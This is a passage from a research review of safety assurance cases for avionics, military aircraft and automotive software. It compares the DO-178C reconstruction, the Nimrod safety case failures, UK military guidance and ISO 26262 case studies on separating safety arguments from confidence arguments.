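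At Level D, objective A-3.1 is part of the main argument. It is one of three claims that support the refinement of the system requirements into high-level requirements. The other two are that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, and that engineers can trace them to the system requirements. The evidence for all three is a data item called Software Verification Results. If A-3.1 fails, the program may meet its high-level requirements and still not meet the system requirements.

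This objective doesn't change at Level C. At Level B, DO-178C adds that the developer must meet it "with independence", which in practice means that someone other than the author does the checking. Holloway and Graydon leave the original claim about the requirements where it was and add a second claim to the Level B confidence argument, that compliance has been shown with independence. The second claim gives the reader a better reason to believe the first, which is unchanged.

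Nine other objectives get the same treatment in that part of the Level B argument. A single argument would have to state each of them twice in the same place, or replace the plain version with the independent one, which would hide what had changed.

### Which objectives went where

Holloway first assumed that each objective would become a claim in one argument or the other. He soon gave this up because some objectives only provide context, such as the one that requires developers to define the activities in their software life cycle. He added a group for these and got the following totals. The last column comes from counting the objectives that serve as claims in the main argument in 2018.

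| Level | Objectives | Primary argument, 2013 | Confidence argument, 2013 | Context, 2013 | Main argument, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 63 | 18 | 31 | 14 | 11 |
| B | 69 | 20 | 35 | 14 | 17 |
| A | 71 | 21 | 36 | 14 | 17 |

Even in 2013, the confidence argument had more objectives than the primary argument at every level. At Level A, it had about half of the objectives.

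Holloway put an objective in the primary argument if the software could not be correct unless the developer met it. Objectives about process, such as problem reporting and change control, went in the confidence argument. So did the objective that tests exercise every statement. Holloway accepts that this objective concerns the product, but a program can be correct even if the tests miss part of it.

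That placement is not clearly right. Holloway's 2012 paper lists finding unintended functions among the purposes of measuring how much of the code the tests reach. Code that nobody linked to a requirement may never run during requirements-based tests, and it could do something dangerous in flight. A program containing such code can still satisfy every requirement it was given, so it passes Holloway's test for correctness. The search for unintended code is therefore partly a search for hazards, yet it is placed in the confidence layer.

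The biggest change between 2013 and 2018 concerned low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write the code. DO-178C introduces objectives for them at Level C, and the first version of the Level C case had a claim about them in the main argument. After "further reflection", and with the agreement of several DO-178C experts, Holloway and Graydon moved low-level requirements to the confidence argument. They don't explain why, but the move follows from Holloway's test, because the finished program can meet its high-level requirements even if the detailed design is poor. This partly explains why the Level C figure drops from 18 to 11.

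They did not apply the test everywhere, though. The main argument includes the Level C objective that high-level requirements conform to the team's own standards for writing requirements, but a program can be correct even if its requirements document breaks those standards. The main argument also includes the Level B objective that low-level requirements be verifiable, although the Level C objectives on low-level requirements are in the confidence argument.

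The 2011 entry rule would give yet another result because, read strictly, it would exclude A-3.1, which is a claim about a requirements document and not about the system itself. Holloway and Graydon say that the objectives separate "rather cleanly" with a few exceptions. That may be a fair impression, but the division changed during the project and depends on which rule is used. Two teams sorting the same 71 objectives would probably disagree about a fair number.

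### One confidence argument for the whole level

Holloway and Graydon used the general idea of a confidence argument but not the claim points, and they changed how they arranged the two layers as the work went on. The 2013 draft had several confidence arguments for Level D. One addressed whether the data items were adequate evidence, and Holloway planned others for the step from correctness to the top claim and for each of the two refinements. This is close to the 2011 method, which ties each piece of confidence argument to a particular link.

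By 2018 each level had one confidence argument, attached to the strategy of arguing by correctness. This makes the diagrams simpler and suits a standard whose process objectives mostly apply to the whole project. But a reader who doubts a particular claim, such as that the code is compatible with the target computer, has no link from it to the reasons for believing it. The reader has to search the general confidence argument for the relevant claims.

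The appendix on tools shows the more targeted form of confidence argument. Developers who use a tool to produce or check airborne software may have to qualify it under the sister document DO-330, with a rigour that depends on the software's level and on what the tool does. Holloway and Graydon attach a small confidence argument only to the step of deciding which tools need qualifying, because the rest of the argument would give little assurance if the developers got that wrong.

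### What Level A adds

The main argument for Level A, which covers the most critical software, has one supporting claim, the whole Level B conclusion. Everything else that DO-178C requires for Level A goes into the confidence argument. Holloway and Graydon state that all the differences between the objectives for the two levels are matters of confidence.

Level A adds two objectives to Level B. One sets a stricter measure of test coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage. A decision in a program may combine several conditions, such as "if the wheels are down and the speed is low". Level B tests have to produce every outcome of the whole decision, and Level A tests also have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The other new objective covers any code in the finished program that engineers cannot trace to the source code. Level A also requires independence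 for more of the objectives it shares with Level B.

If the classification is right, a developer who moves from Level B to Level A makes the same claim about what the software does, and the extra work justifies more confidence in that claim. This is useful to a manager who wants to know what the extra money buys. It would be hard to see from the tables in DO-178C, which list the objectives without separating those that support the claim from those that support confidence in it.

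However, this finding depends on where the line falls between the primary and confidence arguments. In 2013, Holloway had put one more objective in the primary argument at Level A than at Level B. The arguments for DO-330 match this finding at the top, where the most demanding class of tool adds nothing to the primary argument of the class below. But DO-330 closely follows the structure of DO-178C, and the same two researchers sorted the objectives in both, so this is not much of an independent check.

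### The weak points it exposed

Holloway and Graydon assessed whether the argument was adequate only after finishing it. They found the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, and identified several places where DO-178C depends on things it does not establish.

The most important assumption concerns the system requirements. If those requirements overlook a dangerous state, or require the aircraft to enter one, a developer can follow DO-178C perfectly and still correctly implement a bad requirement. Holloway and Graydon write that people in the airborne software business understand this well, but that some critics of the guidance seem unaware of it because it is so well hidden in the text. They also doubt whether software development and safety assessment can stay separate as more of an aircraft's functions move into software.

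Another gap concerns the data items, which supply the evidence at the bottom of every branch. DO-178C lists six qualities that each item should have, including completeness, consistency and unambiguity. Some of its objectives test for some of these qualities in some documents, but none directly requires a developer to show that the requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon therefore assume in the confidence argument, at all four levels, that the data items have all six qualities. They suggest that some assessors demand more proof of this than others, which may account for some of the variation in effort that applicants report.

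For most steps, neither DO-178C nor its companion explains why the supporting claims are enough. Holloway and Graydon had ruled out guessing, so they filled these gaps with statements that merely assert sufficiency. For Level D, for example, the statement is in effect that it is enough to show that the high-level requirements are compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable. They expected that if they supplied their own reasons, every reader would find something to dispute. The committee that wrote DO-178C had generally agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed, but had agreed very little on why, and even less on why each objective starts at a particular level.

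The 2011 paper called for a confidence argument to address exactly this kind of step. The DO-178C confidence arguments give only general grounds, such as good planning and version control. They don't list assurance deficits or explain why three checks on the requirements suffice at Level D while Level C needs six. The gap comes from the standard, not the reconstruction, but it means that the confidence layer here is mostly a collection of process requirements. The omission is serious, because half of the doubts in the Open PCA pump review concerned inferences.

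Most of these findings probably did not depend on splitting the argument into two layers. Any careful attempt to write the argument down, in one layer or two, would have exposed the assumption about system requirements and the bare assertions of sufficiency. The split was more useful for showing the differences between levels, which a single argument would have blurred.

### What readers of the argument said

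Holloway and Graydon asked for outside comments several times. Mike DeWalt, the FAA's former chief scientist for software, gave a detailed critique of the first Level D arguments and agreed with moving the low-level requirements. Other FAA staff commented on later versions. Holloway described the work at length to more than 100 people at an FAA-sponsored conference in 2014 and presented it at a safety symposium in 2015.

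Nobody at these public events expressed strong doubts that the argument was faithful to DO-178C. People did ask why the authors had made certain choices, and three questions were the most common:

- Why are the activities in DO-178C missing from the argument?
- Why do some objectives appear as context, and not as claims that the developer has to prove?
- Why are the low-level requirements in the confidence argument?

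The last of these is a question about the split itself, so the boundary was not obvious even to an audience that knew the standard.

The only general feedback on the split is in Holloway's 2015 conference paper, which Holloway and Graydon reprint. It says that reviewers of earlier versions "commented favorably" on the use of confidence arguments. Holloway does not say how many reviewers did so or what they liked, and nobody compared their understanding of the two-layer version with their understanding of a single argument covering the same material. DeWalt had also encouraged the project from the start. The comments are decent evidence that the reconstruction is accurate, but weak evidence that the separation makes an argument easier to read.

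The project published no figures on effort either, but the 2015 paper gives the size of the case. It had 34 linked diagrams for Levels A to D, containing 131 claims, 176 items of context and 161 references to evidence. By the paper's breakdown, 22 of the diagrams belonged to the confidence arguments and 12 to the main arguments. Holloway had hoped to finish in 2013. The first complete version was ready at the end of that year, but reviews and revisions continued well after that. Few of the intended readers were experts in GSN, so he made the diagrams easier to read by not following the notation strictly, and wrote out 15 of them as structured text.

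### A comparison on a wheel braking system

One benefit Holloway expected from the reconstruction was a better-informed debate about how DO-178C compares with other approaches. In 2013, Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid, all of the University of York, published a comparison of that kind, *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification*. They described how a developer could build an assurance case for the software in an aircraft's wheel braking system, then how a developer could use prescriptive guidelines to gain assurance in the same software, and compared the results.

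The four people who wrote the paper applied both approaches to an example system themselves, without rival teams or a certifier to choose between the two. Their comparison can show what each approach makes visible, but not which would cost a real project less or which a certifier would find clearer.

Hawkins and his co-authors saw a role for both approaches. They concluded that an argument is crucial for explaining how the software evidence supports the safety claims, even when the developer is following a prescriptive standard. In the terms of the 2011 paper, this is largely a question about confidence in evidence. A prescriptive standard specifies which evidence to produce, but the developer still has to explain why that evidence is appropriate to the particular claim about these brakes.

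Explicate '78 reached a similar conclusion by starting from the standard, where Holloway and Graydon found few explanations of why the required evidence is enough. The York group found, while working on a system, that someone has to provide that explanation. The agreement is encouraging, but Hawkins, Kelly and Graydon had all co-written the 2011 proposal, so they could be expected to notice the same gap.

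The York approach to software arguments draws on a catalogue of patterns, reusable outlines that an author fills in for a particular system. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) tried the patterns on two real-world case studies. Two of their criteria were whether the patterns could reveal assurance deficits and whether they kept the case focused on how software contributes to hazards. Both are sensible criteria for a safety argument, but Explicate '78 could not apply them because it had no product to examine and its argument included no hazards.

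### Has any certified aircraft used two layers?

Holloway's papers and the FAA report do not describe any certified aircraft whose developers submitted a safety argument with a separate confidence argument. *Integrating an assurance case into DO-178B compliant software development* (Knight, Rowanhill and colleagues, 2015), presented at an avionics conference, is about fitting an assurance case into the usual approval process. John Knight was also one of the four authors from 2011. But a regulator accepting a two-layer argument would be a further step beyond adding an assurance case to the usual work.

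Holloway and Graydon thought their conclusions were limited because they had no real product to work with. For example, they thought nobody could say in general why three claims about the high-level requirements are enough at Level D, because the answer depends on what a particular project's documents contain and how much confidence that project needs. For this reason, they saw some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product, and they suggested a follow-on project to build an assurance case for a realistic product.

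The reconstruction had one practical use by 2018. The FAA was drafting a short set of "overarching properties" that applicants might one day choose to satisfy instead of DO-178C's objectives. Holloway and Graydon report that their work contributed to the first draft, and that the people working out how to judge whether an applicant satisfies the properties were using an approach based on assurance cases.

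## How have defence projects and regulators separated risk from confidence?

Regulations have required safety cases for British military aircraft since September 2002. Unlike civil avionics, defence therefore has a record of real safety cases for whole aircraft, including one notorious failure. The military regulator now treats confidence as its own topic within the safety case but does not require a separate confidence argument. The published defence projects mostly divided their arguments in other ways, for example by software component or between design and operation.

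### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, summarises the October 2009 independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, in the pitfalls chapter of its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during air-to-air refuelling, entered a compartment further aft and ignited on a hot-air pipe, and that it was at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had failed.

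The Nimrod's safety case, completed by 2005, was the best opportunity to find this danger. Several of its faults match the kinds of doubt that the 2011 proposal by Hawkins and colleagues was meant to expose. The last column below uses their classification, which did not exist when Haddon-Cave wrote.

| What the safety case stated or left out | What was true | Assertion that a confidence argument would examine |
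|---|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression equipment protected the compartment | The compartment had neither | The design description matches the aircraft (context) |
| Crews used the hot-air pipe only to start the engines | They routinely used it in flight, to supply extra air conditioning | The description of use matches what crews do (context) |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot-air pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | The description matches the aircraft's present condition (context) |
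| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were 30 coupling leaks in 1988, and about one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | The leak rate is trustworthy (evidence) |
| No hazard from fuel leaving the valve and re-entering the fuselage | Earlier flights had shown that this happened | The hazard list is complete (context) |

Four of these five faults concern context, but few of the doubts in the Open PCA pump review do. This may be partly because a reviewer can spot a weak inference by reading, but has to look at the aircraft, or ask the people who fly and maintain it, to learn that it is described wrongly. Haddon-Cave complained that operators and maintainers had too little say in safety cases. Operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed.

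A claim point on the design description would have required somebody to write down why the description should be believed, but the reason given could still have been poor. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. The 2011 template accepts a lack of adverse reports, so under it those 30 years would have looked like excellent evidence. The contractor's baseline reports also left over 30% of the hazards unclassified and 40% open. A reviewer who was prepared to object could have noticed this without a separate confidence argument.

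Only some of Haddon-Cave's general criticisms of safety cases support adding a separate confidence argument. He objected that safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and removing supporting material from the safety argument should help with that. He also objected that they argued for safety without asking why the platform might be unsafe, and looking for assurance deficits should help there. His other objections were to excessive length, to oversized GSN charts from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft type, and to auditors who checked process rather than substance. A confidence argument adds more boxes, many of them about process, so a carelessly written one could make all three problems worse.

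The review and the 2011 paper are not fully independent. Haddon-Cave suggested that a 2008 article by Tim Kelly, on the traps that safety case authors fall into, should be compulsory reading. Kelly and three others then proposed the split in the 2011 paper.

### What the military manual asks for under "confidence"

The Ministry of Defence formed the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010. The MAA's regulation *RA1205 Issue 8* requires a safety case for every air system on, or destined for, the UK Military Aircraft Register. The manual gives guidance on that regulation.

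The MAA first issued the manual in 2019, as the Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 19/13* confirms. It had commissioned research from Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry, industry and academia. The MAA was concerned that safety cases were too often just stores of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim. The current text is Issue 3, from March 2023. Its amendment notice, the Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 23/07*, describes the changes from Issue 2 as corrections to formatting only. No later issue appears in the Military Aviation Authority's *Notice of authorised amendments (NAA) reference table* (2023) up to late August 2026.

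In the manual, the main claim of a safety case has two halves, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. Around this claim the MAA arranges five "facets":

- context, which covers the aircraft, its tasks and the places where it flies
- hazards managed
- regulatory compliance
- confidence in the safety case
- an effective air safety management system, meaning the organisation's continuing arrangements for managing safety

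The MAA groups these facets into three domains: risk, rules and confidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's 2021 guidance similarly divides safety cases into risk, conformance and confidence arguments.

Under the confidence facet, the MAA wants a justification that the safety argument and its evidence "can be relied upon". Suitably qualified people should have gathered and analysed the evidence, and someone should keep reviewing it. The owner of the case should include feedback from internal and external oversight and show that good practice on other aircraft has informed the work. The owner is at first the official in charge of buying the aircraft, and later the senior officer or company manager accountable for flying it. The details change over the aircraft's life:

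| Stage | What the MAA looks for under confidence |
|---|---|
| Early strategy | Operators, maintainers, independent testers and others have helped to define the context and analyse the hazards |
| Choosing the aircraft | The owner can account for the origin of each safety requirement and the credentials of the people supporting the tests, and has arranged independent testing |
| Test flying | Independent assessors have contributed to the design and the ground tests, and have a place in the test plan |
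| In service | There are independent test, evaluation and safety assessment reports, and the owner has dealt with earlier criticisms from the MAA and other assessors |

At each stage the MAA also asks about the owner's main concerns, or any shortage of evidence, in the other four facets. Once the aircraft is flying, the owner must explain how those concerns are compatible with judging the risks tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. This is the closest the manual comes to a list of assurance deficits, but it covers whole facets and does not point to a particular inference or test report.

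The confidence facet gives authors a reason to write a separate argument but does not require one. The MAA intends each facet to focus reviewers' attention and form the basis of an explicit argument. But it prescribes no technique and supplies no template, because it wants owners to think the argument through themselves. An owner could satisfy the confidence facet with a chapter on reviews and qualifications that has no links to individual steps of the safety argument.

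The manual's worked example mixes the two kinds of material. The example is generic rather than a case for a particular aircraft, and it follows one thread of argument down to the evidence that aircrew are competent. Aircrew logbooks support the claim that crews have flown enough to stay in practice. The MAA points out that logbooks are only useful evidence if someone keeps them up to date, so it adds evidence that supervisors check them. The manual puts these checks in the main argument as another item of evidence for the same claim, whereas a two-layer argument would put them in a confidence argument attached to the logbooks.

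In the example, one claim is that flying orders mitigate the hazards, which assumes that the team has identified all credible hazards. The MAA says that the owner must justify this assumption elsewhere in the safety case, most likely through the safety management system. The FDA asked pump makers to address the same issue with a separate argument, but the MAA doesn't specify what form the justification should take.

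The most definite requirement is for independent assurance, in which someone outside the team examines the safety case. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 22/28*, which introduced the current regulation, this must happen before the aircraft enters service. The owner may choose who does it, provided that commercial interests, colleagues and rank do not unduly influence them. The requirement responds directly to the failure of scrutiny in the Nimrod case, and it works equally well whether the safety and confidence arguments are combined or separate.

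### How industry and researchers divided the argument

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a collaboration of UK avionics companies, developed modular safety cases for military aircraft software before the 2011 proposal. The aim was to limit the cost of change by letting engineers revisit only the affected part of the safety case when one program changes. They therefore divide the argument into modules that match parts of the software. For example, the argument about a navigation program might rely on the claim that the operating system stops other programs from overwriting the navigation program's memory. The operating system's own module supports that claim.

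This shortens the main argument, as a confidence argument is also supposed to do, but it moves different material. The claim about memory concerns how the software behaves, and if it is false the navigation program may be unsafe, so it remains part of the safety argument. An author can also use a module for a shared argument about process, such as why a testing tool is trustworthy, which would be closer to a confidence argument. The module boundary alone doesn't show which kind of argument is inside, so modular safety cases are compatible with the two layers but don't separate safety from confidence by themselves.

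In the manual, the MAA also advises owners to consider a separate module for high-risk activities such as air-to-air refuelling, because a single argument for the whole aircraft can obscure the precautions those activities need.

Research for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, dealt with confidence more directly. Standish (2020), in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, a doctoral thesis that Dstl sponsored, starts from the usual practice of judging software by the process that produced it. If assessors accept only process evidence, they may exclude good technical solutions that lack it. Standish wanted to let developers combine independent kinds of evidence, and built a tool to help decision makers choose the combination. The tool:

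- describes each item of evidence by a set of attributes
- records expert judgements with fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with matters of degree
- shows how confidence spreads through a collection of evidence
- takes into account practical matters such as cost and time
- searches for efficient combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates found so far

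Standish applied the tool to several defence case studies and concluded that diverse evidence can achieve compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. The method assesses confidence, but it is not clearly a two-layer argument. His abstract describes ways to judge and combine evidence but no division between a safety argument and a confidence argument. His reported result concerns compliance, so the thesis does not show whether separation helped.

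*A new systems engineering structured assurance methodology for complex systems* (Farnell, Saddington and Lacey, 2019) describes how the UK prepared for its first certification of the F-35B, a stealth fighter now in service. Farnell was the official accountable for that certification. In 2011 the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) told him that the aircraft would not receive a release to service, the authorisation for normal military flying, because the design was immature and the MAA did not recognise its design standards. The American designers had worked to a US military handbook, while the MAA expected a British defence standard.

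Farnell's team compared the aircraft with the British standards to find the gaps. A build inspection also showed that the aircraft differed from its intended design, and flight testing showed that its performance differed from predictions. The Nimrod safety case had missed differences between the Nimrod and its description. In Farnell's project, a confidence argument could have recorded the findings, but it could not have replaced the inspection and flight tests.

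Farnell and colleagues concluded that looking at safety alone would give an incomplete picture, and they developed a method that compares both safety and performance with what was expected. The method supported flights by the first three British aircraft under a test permit from July 2012 until November 2017, when the MAA granted the release to service.

The account of the F-35B work says that the method provides a "confidence assessment", but it treats confidence as a product of the whole exercise, not as the subject of a second argument. The work also deliberately combined safety with performance, on the view that the two are hard to separate in a complex system. The F-35B is therefore not an example of a two-layer argument in service.

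Farnell and colleagues report that the method was unpopular with some of the people delivering the programme because it set out the aircraft's shortfalls so clearly, which is some evidence that it disclosed them. Their account is plausible, but they are describing their own method. The aircraft's release also followed years of data gathering and restrictions on how pilots could fly, so it is impossible to say how much the method contributed to it.

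### Splitting off the operational argument

Several of the Nimrod faults arose while the aircraft was in service. Crews used the pipe differently from its description, the insulation deteriorated and couplings leaked more often than expected. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes a separate argument for problems that arise in service. It notes that most guidance is about safety cases written during design. Operational managers tend to think about whether people are following the rules and whether the barriers against each hazard are intact. Some writers have concluded that safety cases are the wrong tool for operations and prefer diagrams of those barriers. Fenn and colleagues disagree because a list of barriers does not explain how each one contributes to safety.

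Their solution, the operational claim point, uses the same black rectangle in GSN as an assurance claim point. It marks a place where the design-time safety argument depends on what people do once the system is in use. An operational argument with the same name as the claim point covers how they will do it throughout the system's life.

One of their examples concerns the emergency chutes on an airliner. The chutes deploy automatically when someone opens a door, so cabin crew have to switch the doors to manual at the end of an ordinary flight. In outline, the argument looks like this:

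- Claim: the chutes deploy whenever the doors open, unless the crew have disabled them.
  - Claim: the chutes deploy unless the doors are set to manual.
    - Context: the design of the chute system. An operational claim point asks whether maintenance keeps the system to that design.
    - Evidence: design verification results. An assurance claim point asks whether these are sufficient.
  - Claim: the crew set the doors to manual before opening them in normal operation.
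    - Evidence: a required operating procedure. An operational claim point asks whether crews carry it out correctly.

The operational argument about maintenance relies on the review of maintenance logs before each flight and on the servicing schedule, which includes an independent inspector's approval of any work on the chutes. The operational argument about the doors relies on crew training, rehearsals and a check by a second person on every flight.

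They also return to the insulin pump from 2011 and attach both kinds of claim point to its hazard list. The confidence argument covers whether the designers identified all the hazards, and the operational argument covers whether anyone will notice new hazards once patients use the pump. Both questions apply to the Nimrod. Even if its hazard list had been complete at the design stage, somebody would still have had to add the fuel that later re-entered the fuselage.

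The operational argument is linked in the same way as a confidence argument, but its content is different. If cabin crew forget to set a door to manual, a chute can deploy by accident. Their action therefore directly controls a hazard, and the 2011 entry rule would put it in the safety argument. Fenn and colleagues are in effect dividing the safety argument by when the evidence arises and who needs to read it. Their operational arguments also contain confidence material. They describe the second person's check of the doors as providing additional confidence, although it also reduces the risk by catching mistakes.

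Fenn and colleagues expect operators to benefit from seeing only the parts that concern them, and designers from stating what they need operators to do. Military experience gives one reason to take the links seriously. The MAA's manual reports a Niteworks finding that many safety cases kept equipment risks apart from the combined risk, which made it hard to connect the equipment assessment to the overall safety claim. The MAA responded by asking for a single argument that brings together the aircraft, the people and the environment. Operational claim points might preserve that connection while keeping the arguments apart, but a badly maintained link would recreate the problem Niteworks found.

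The paper reports no trial of the proposal. Like the York comparison on a wheel braking system, it relies on its own worked examples. Its list of future work includes evaluation with designers and operators, ways to handle several operators of the same system, and ways to detect weaknesses that different operational precautions share.

### How secrecy limits the evidence

Dstl and the University of Bristol published Standish's thesis with sensitive material redacted. The redactions were kept to a minimum so that the quality of the research would still show, but readers cannot fully check how the tool performed on the case studies. Standish also lists reports to the ministry, one of which has the aircraft's name removed from its title.

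Secrecy affects the people doing the work as well as outside readers. Farnell and colleagues say that security and intellectual property concerns can restrict access to product data, and describe the special arrangements with American agencies that the UK needed for the F-35B. A confidence argument depends on this kind of data, such as who ran a test and on which version. A buyer who cannot see it has to record an assurance deficit or take the supplier's word.

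Published military safety cases are not a representative sample. The Nimrod safety case is known in detail because a fatal accident led to a public review, whereas a safety case that worked well would normally remain unpublished. The lack of a published military example with linked safety and confidence arguments is therefore weak evidence that none exists. For the same reason, the Nimrod faults do not show how common such faults are in military safety cases, or whether they are less common in cases with a separate confidence argument.

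## Has the car industry separated the two arguments?

Car makers who follow ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard, have to write a safety case for each safety-related electronic system. Many produced a record of compliance instead of an argument, so the industrial studies of 2012 and 2013 largely dealt with how to write one. Those studies separate claims about the product from claims about the process, a distinction that overlaps with the split between safety and confidence but isn't the same. The claim points that Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 appear later, in research on software that recognises pedestrians.

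### What ISO 26262 requires

The first edition of ISO 26262 came out in 2011 and deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*, set out the reasoning behind it. Eight of the nine worked for car makers, suppliers and consultancies, and the ninth, Ibrahim Habli, was at York. In their account, a developer does the following:

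1. Define the "item", which is the system under examination and its function in the vehicle.
2. Identify the hazardous events. Each is a hazard in a particular driving situation, such as unwanted acceleration near pedestrians.
3. Rate each event for the severity of the harm, the probability of being in that situation (exposure) and the ability of people at risk to avoid the harm (controllability). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding.
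4. Set a safety goal that would prevent or mitigate the event.
5. Choose safety measures to achieve the goal, such as fault detection, and refine them into requirements for hardware and software.

At each step the developer must produce documents called work products. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, counted 118 work products and 519 requirements.

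Every compliant system therefore shares the same outline argument, which ISO 26262 leaves implicit. A developer who completes all the work products has a good conformance argument and can easily mistake it for a safety argument, since both follow the same outline. ISO 26262 defines the safety case as an argument, but Birch and colleagues found no practical guidance in it on how to write or review one. They give no counts, but in their experience many safety cases concentrated on processes, and the worst were bulky documents that did little more than repeat the standard.

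Chowdhury and colleagues, who worked at McMaster University and a Toyota research company, turned the clauses of ISO 26262 into claims for a reusable template. Most of the template is about conformance to the standard, but one rule goes beyond that. If a claim depends on a complete list, as "the design mitigates all hazards" does, the author must add a claim explaining why no further hazards are likely to exist. The thoroughness of the search and the expertise of the people who did it support this added claim. The template keeps it in the main argument rather than in a separate confidence case like FDA's.

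### Scania's fuel level display

In *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in Compliance with ISO 26262* (2012), Dardar, Gallina and colleagues built parts of a safety case for the system that estimates and displays the fuel level in Scania's trucks. This was a research exercise on a real product, and Scania did not have to follow ISO 26262, which at the time covered only passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes. The hazard is a false reading, because if the display shows too much fuel, the engine may stop in heavy traffic and the driver may lose power steering.

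The researchers studied the system, the standard and Scania's development process, and interviewed the employees who developed the system. They compared the evidence the standard requires with the evidence Scania had. Scania already had requirements, a failure analysis, simulations of driving uphill and downhill, test reports and some model checking. It lacked ASIL ratings, safety goals, the requirements that follow from those goals, and a way to trace each hazard to the design. The researchers supplied these. They also did an additional hazard analysis, which found no new hazards.

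In their published example, a claim about the hazard analysis divides directly into two branches. The process branch covers whether the right people carried out the right steps, and the product branch covers what the analysis contains. Three items of evidence appear in both, because the existence of a hazard report shows that somebody did the analysis, and its content shows which risks the design must deal with. Holloway and Graydon found a similar overlap in DO-178C, where one objective about requirements belonged in both layers.

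Dardar and colleagues' reasoning was similar to that of the 2011 proposal. They thought that product arguments might seem more important at first, but that readers also need confidence in the evidence, which process arguments provide. They recommended clearly separating the two so that companies can reuse the process part and regulators can check it more easily, but they did not test either benefit.

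The structure is still some way from a two-layer argument. Both branches support the same claim, so following the process counts as direct support. In the 2011 method, a reason to trust the fuel simulations would instead attach to the simulation results. The process branch mostly shows that engineers followed the steps in ISO 26262, which is weaker than showing that a particular result is right. Two of the researchers later studied confidence itself in Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), which treats it as the degree of belief in a claim.

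The study also gives some idea of why companies might stop at compliance. Even for this rather simple system, full compliance would require almost 100 work products. Dardar and colleagues cite earlier interviews and workshops at three vehicle manufacturers, where people expected a safety case to add work without replacing any existing document.

### Unwanted acceleration in an electric car

Birch and colleagues thought that documenting the outline argument of ISO 26262 was of little use by itself, because it is the same for everyone. They wanted developers to write down the reasons specific to the product, which they call the safety rationale. Their case study uses a typical electric car with commercially sensitive details removed, so it is realistic but does not describe a particular model.

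Birch and colleagues consider unintended acceleration during a low-speed manoeuvre among pedestrians, a hazardous event they rate ASIL B. The safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. Engineers would normally record this goal and then show that the car meets it. Birch and colleagues also argue that meeting it is enough, because below this limit the driver can slow down and stop before hitting anyone.

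The design has to keep within the limit when something fails. The controller compares two independent pedal sensors and checks its own torque request against the pedal position. The inverter, which powers the motor, checks its output against that request. If any of these checks finds an error, the system caps the torque at a safe value. In outline, the argument is:

- Claim: unintended acceleration near pedestrians poses no unreasonable risk.
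  - Claim (rationale): meeting the safety goal would remove the unreasonable risk.
  - Claim: the design achieves the safety goal.
    - Claim (rationale): the error checks and torque cap would achieve the goal.
    - Claim: the design includes the error checks and torque cap.

The complete argument also has four confidence claims, one each for the item definition, the hazard analysis, the safety goal and the set of safety measures. This is closer to the 2011 proposal than the Scania case is, because each confidence claim concerns an identifiable part of the safety argument. But the four claims are placeholders with no supporting argument. Birch and colleagues say only that such claims should refer to the processes used to produce the work products. These processes are more rigorous at higher ASILs.

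The rationale claims are harder to place. They justify a step from one claim to another, and Hawkins and colleagues would put such a justification in the confidence argument. But whether a driver can stop in time is a fact about the car and its driver, so under the 2011 entry rule it belongs in the safety argument, where Birch and colleagues put it. Their arrangement seems sensible because the main argument then includes the reasons for individual steps. Those reasons were missing from the DO-178C reconstruction.

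Birch and colleagues report benefits from several sides:

- Car makers had been receiving long lists of requirements and work products from which they could not tell whether the safety goals were met. Long question sessions often revealed that the rationale existed only in engineers' heads. Where engineers wrote it down, they understood their own system better.
- Suppliers, who often design a system years before they have a customer for it, could state their assumptions for the customer to confirm.
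- Assessors had relied on interviews and on trawling through documents. With a written rationale, they could review the reasons for a safety goal before anyone had designed the system, when changes are cheaper.

These accounts come from experienced practitioners describing their own work, and they include no timings or comparison group. The benefits they report came from writing down the product rationale, so they provide little evidence about separate confidence arguments.

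### One argument full of doubts at BlackBerry QNX

BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, went from two assurance cases to one, a change Hobbs (2019) describes from inside the company in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. For six certifications between 2010 and 2016, QNX prepared a GSN argument because external auditors expected that format, and a Bayesian belief network to convince its own safety engineers. The network is a diagram that calculates how probabilities at the level of evidence affect the claims above. Both covered the whole case, so QNX had not separated safety from confidence, although only the network could express degrees of doubt.

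For its 2018 certification, QNX prepared a single GSN argument and added eliminative argumentation, a method developed at the Software Engineering Institute. The engineers write down every reason they can think of that the system might be unsafe, then try to eliminate each one. They consider whether the claim is wrong, whether the evidence is wrong, and whether the evidence fails to support the claim even if both are right.

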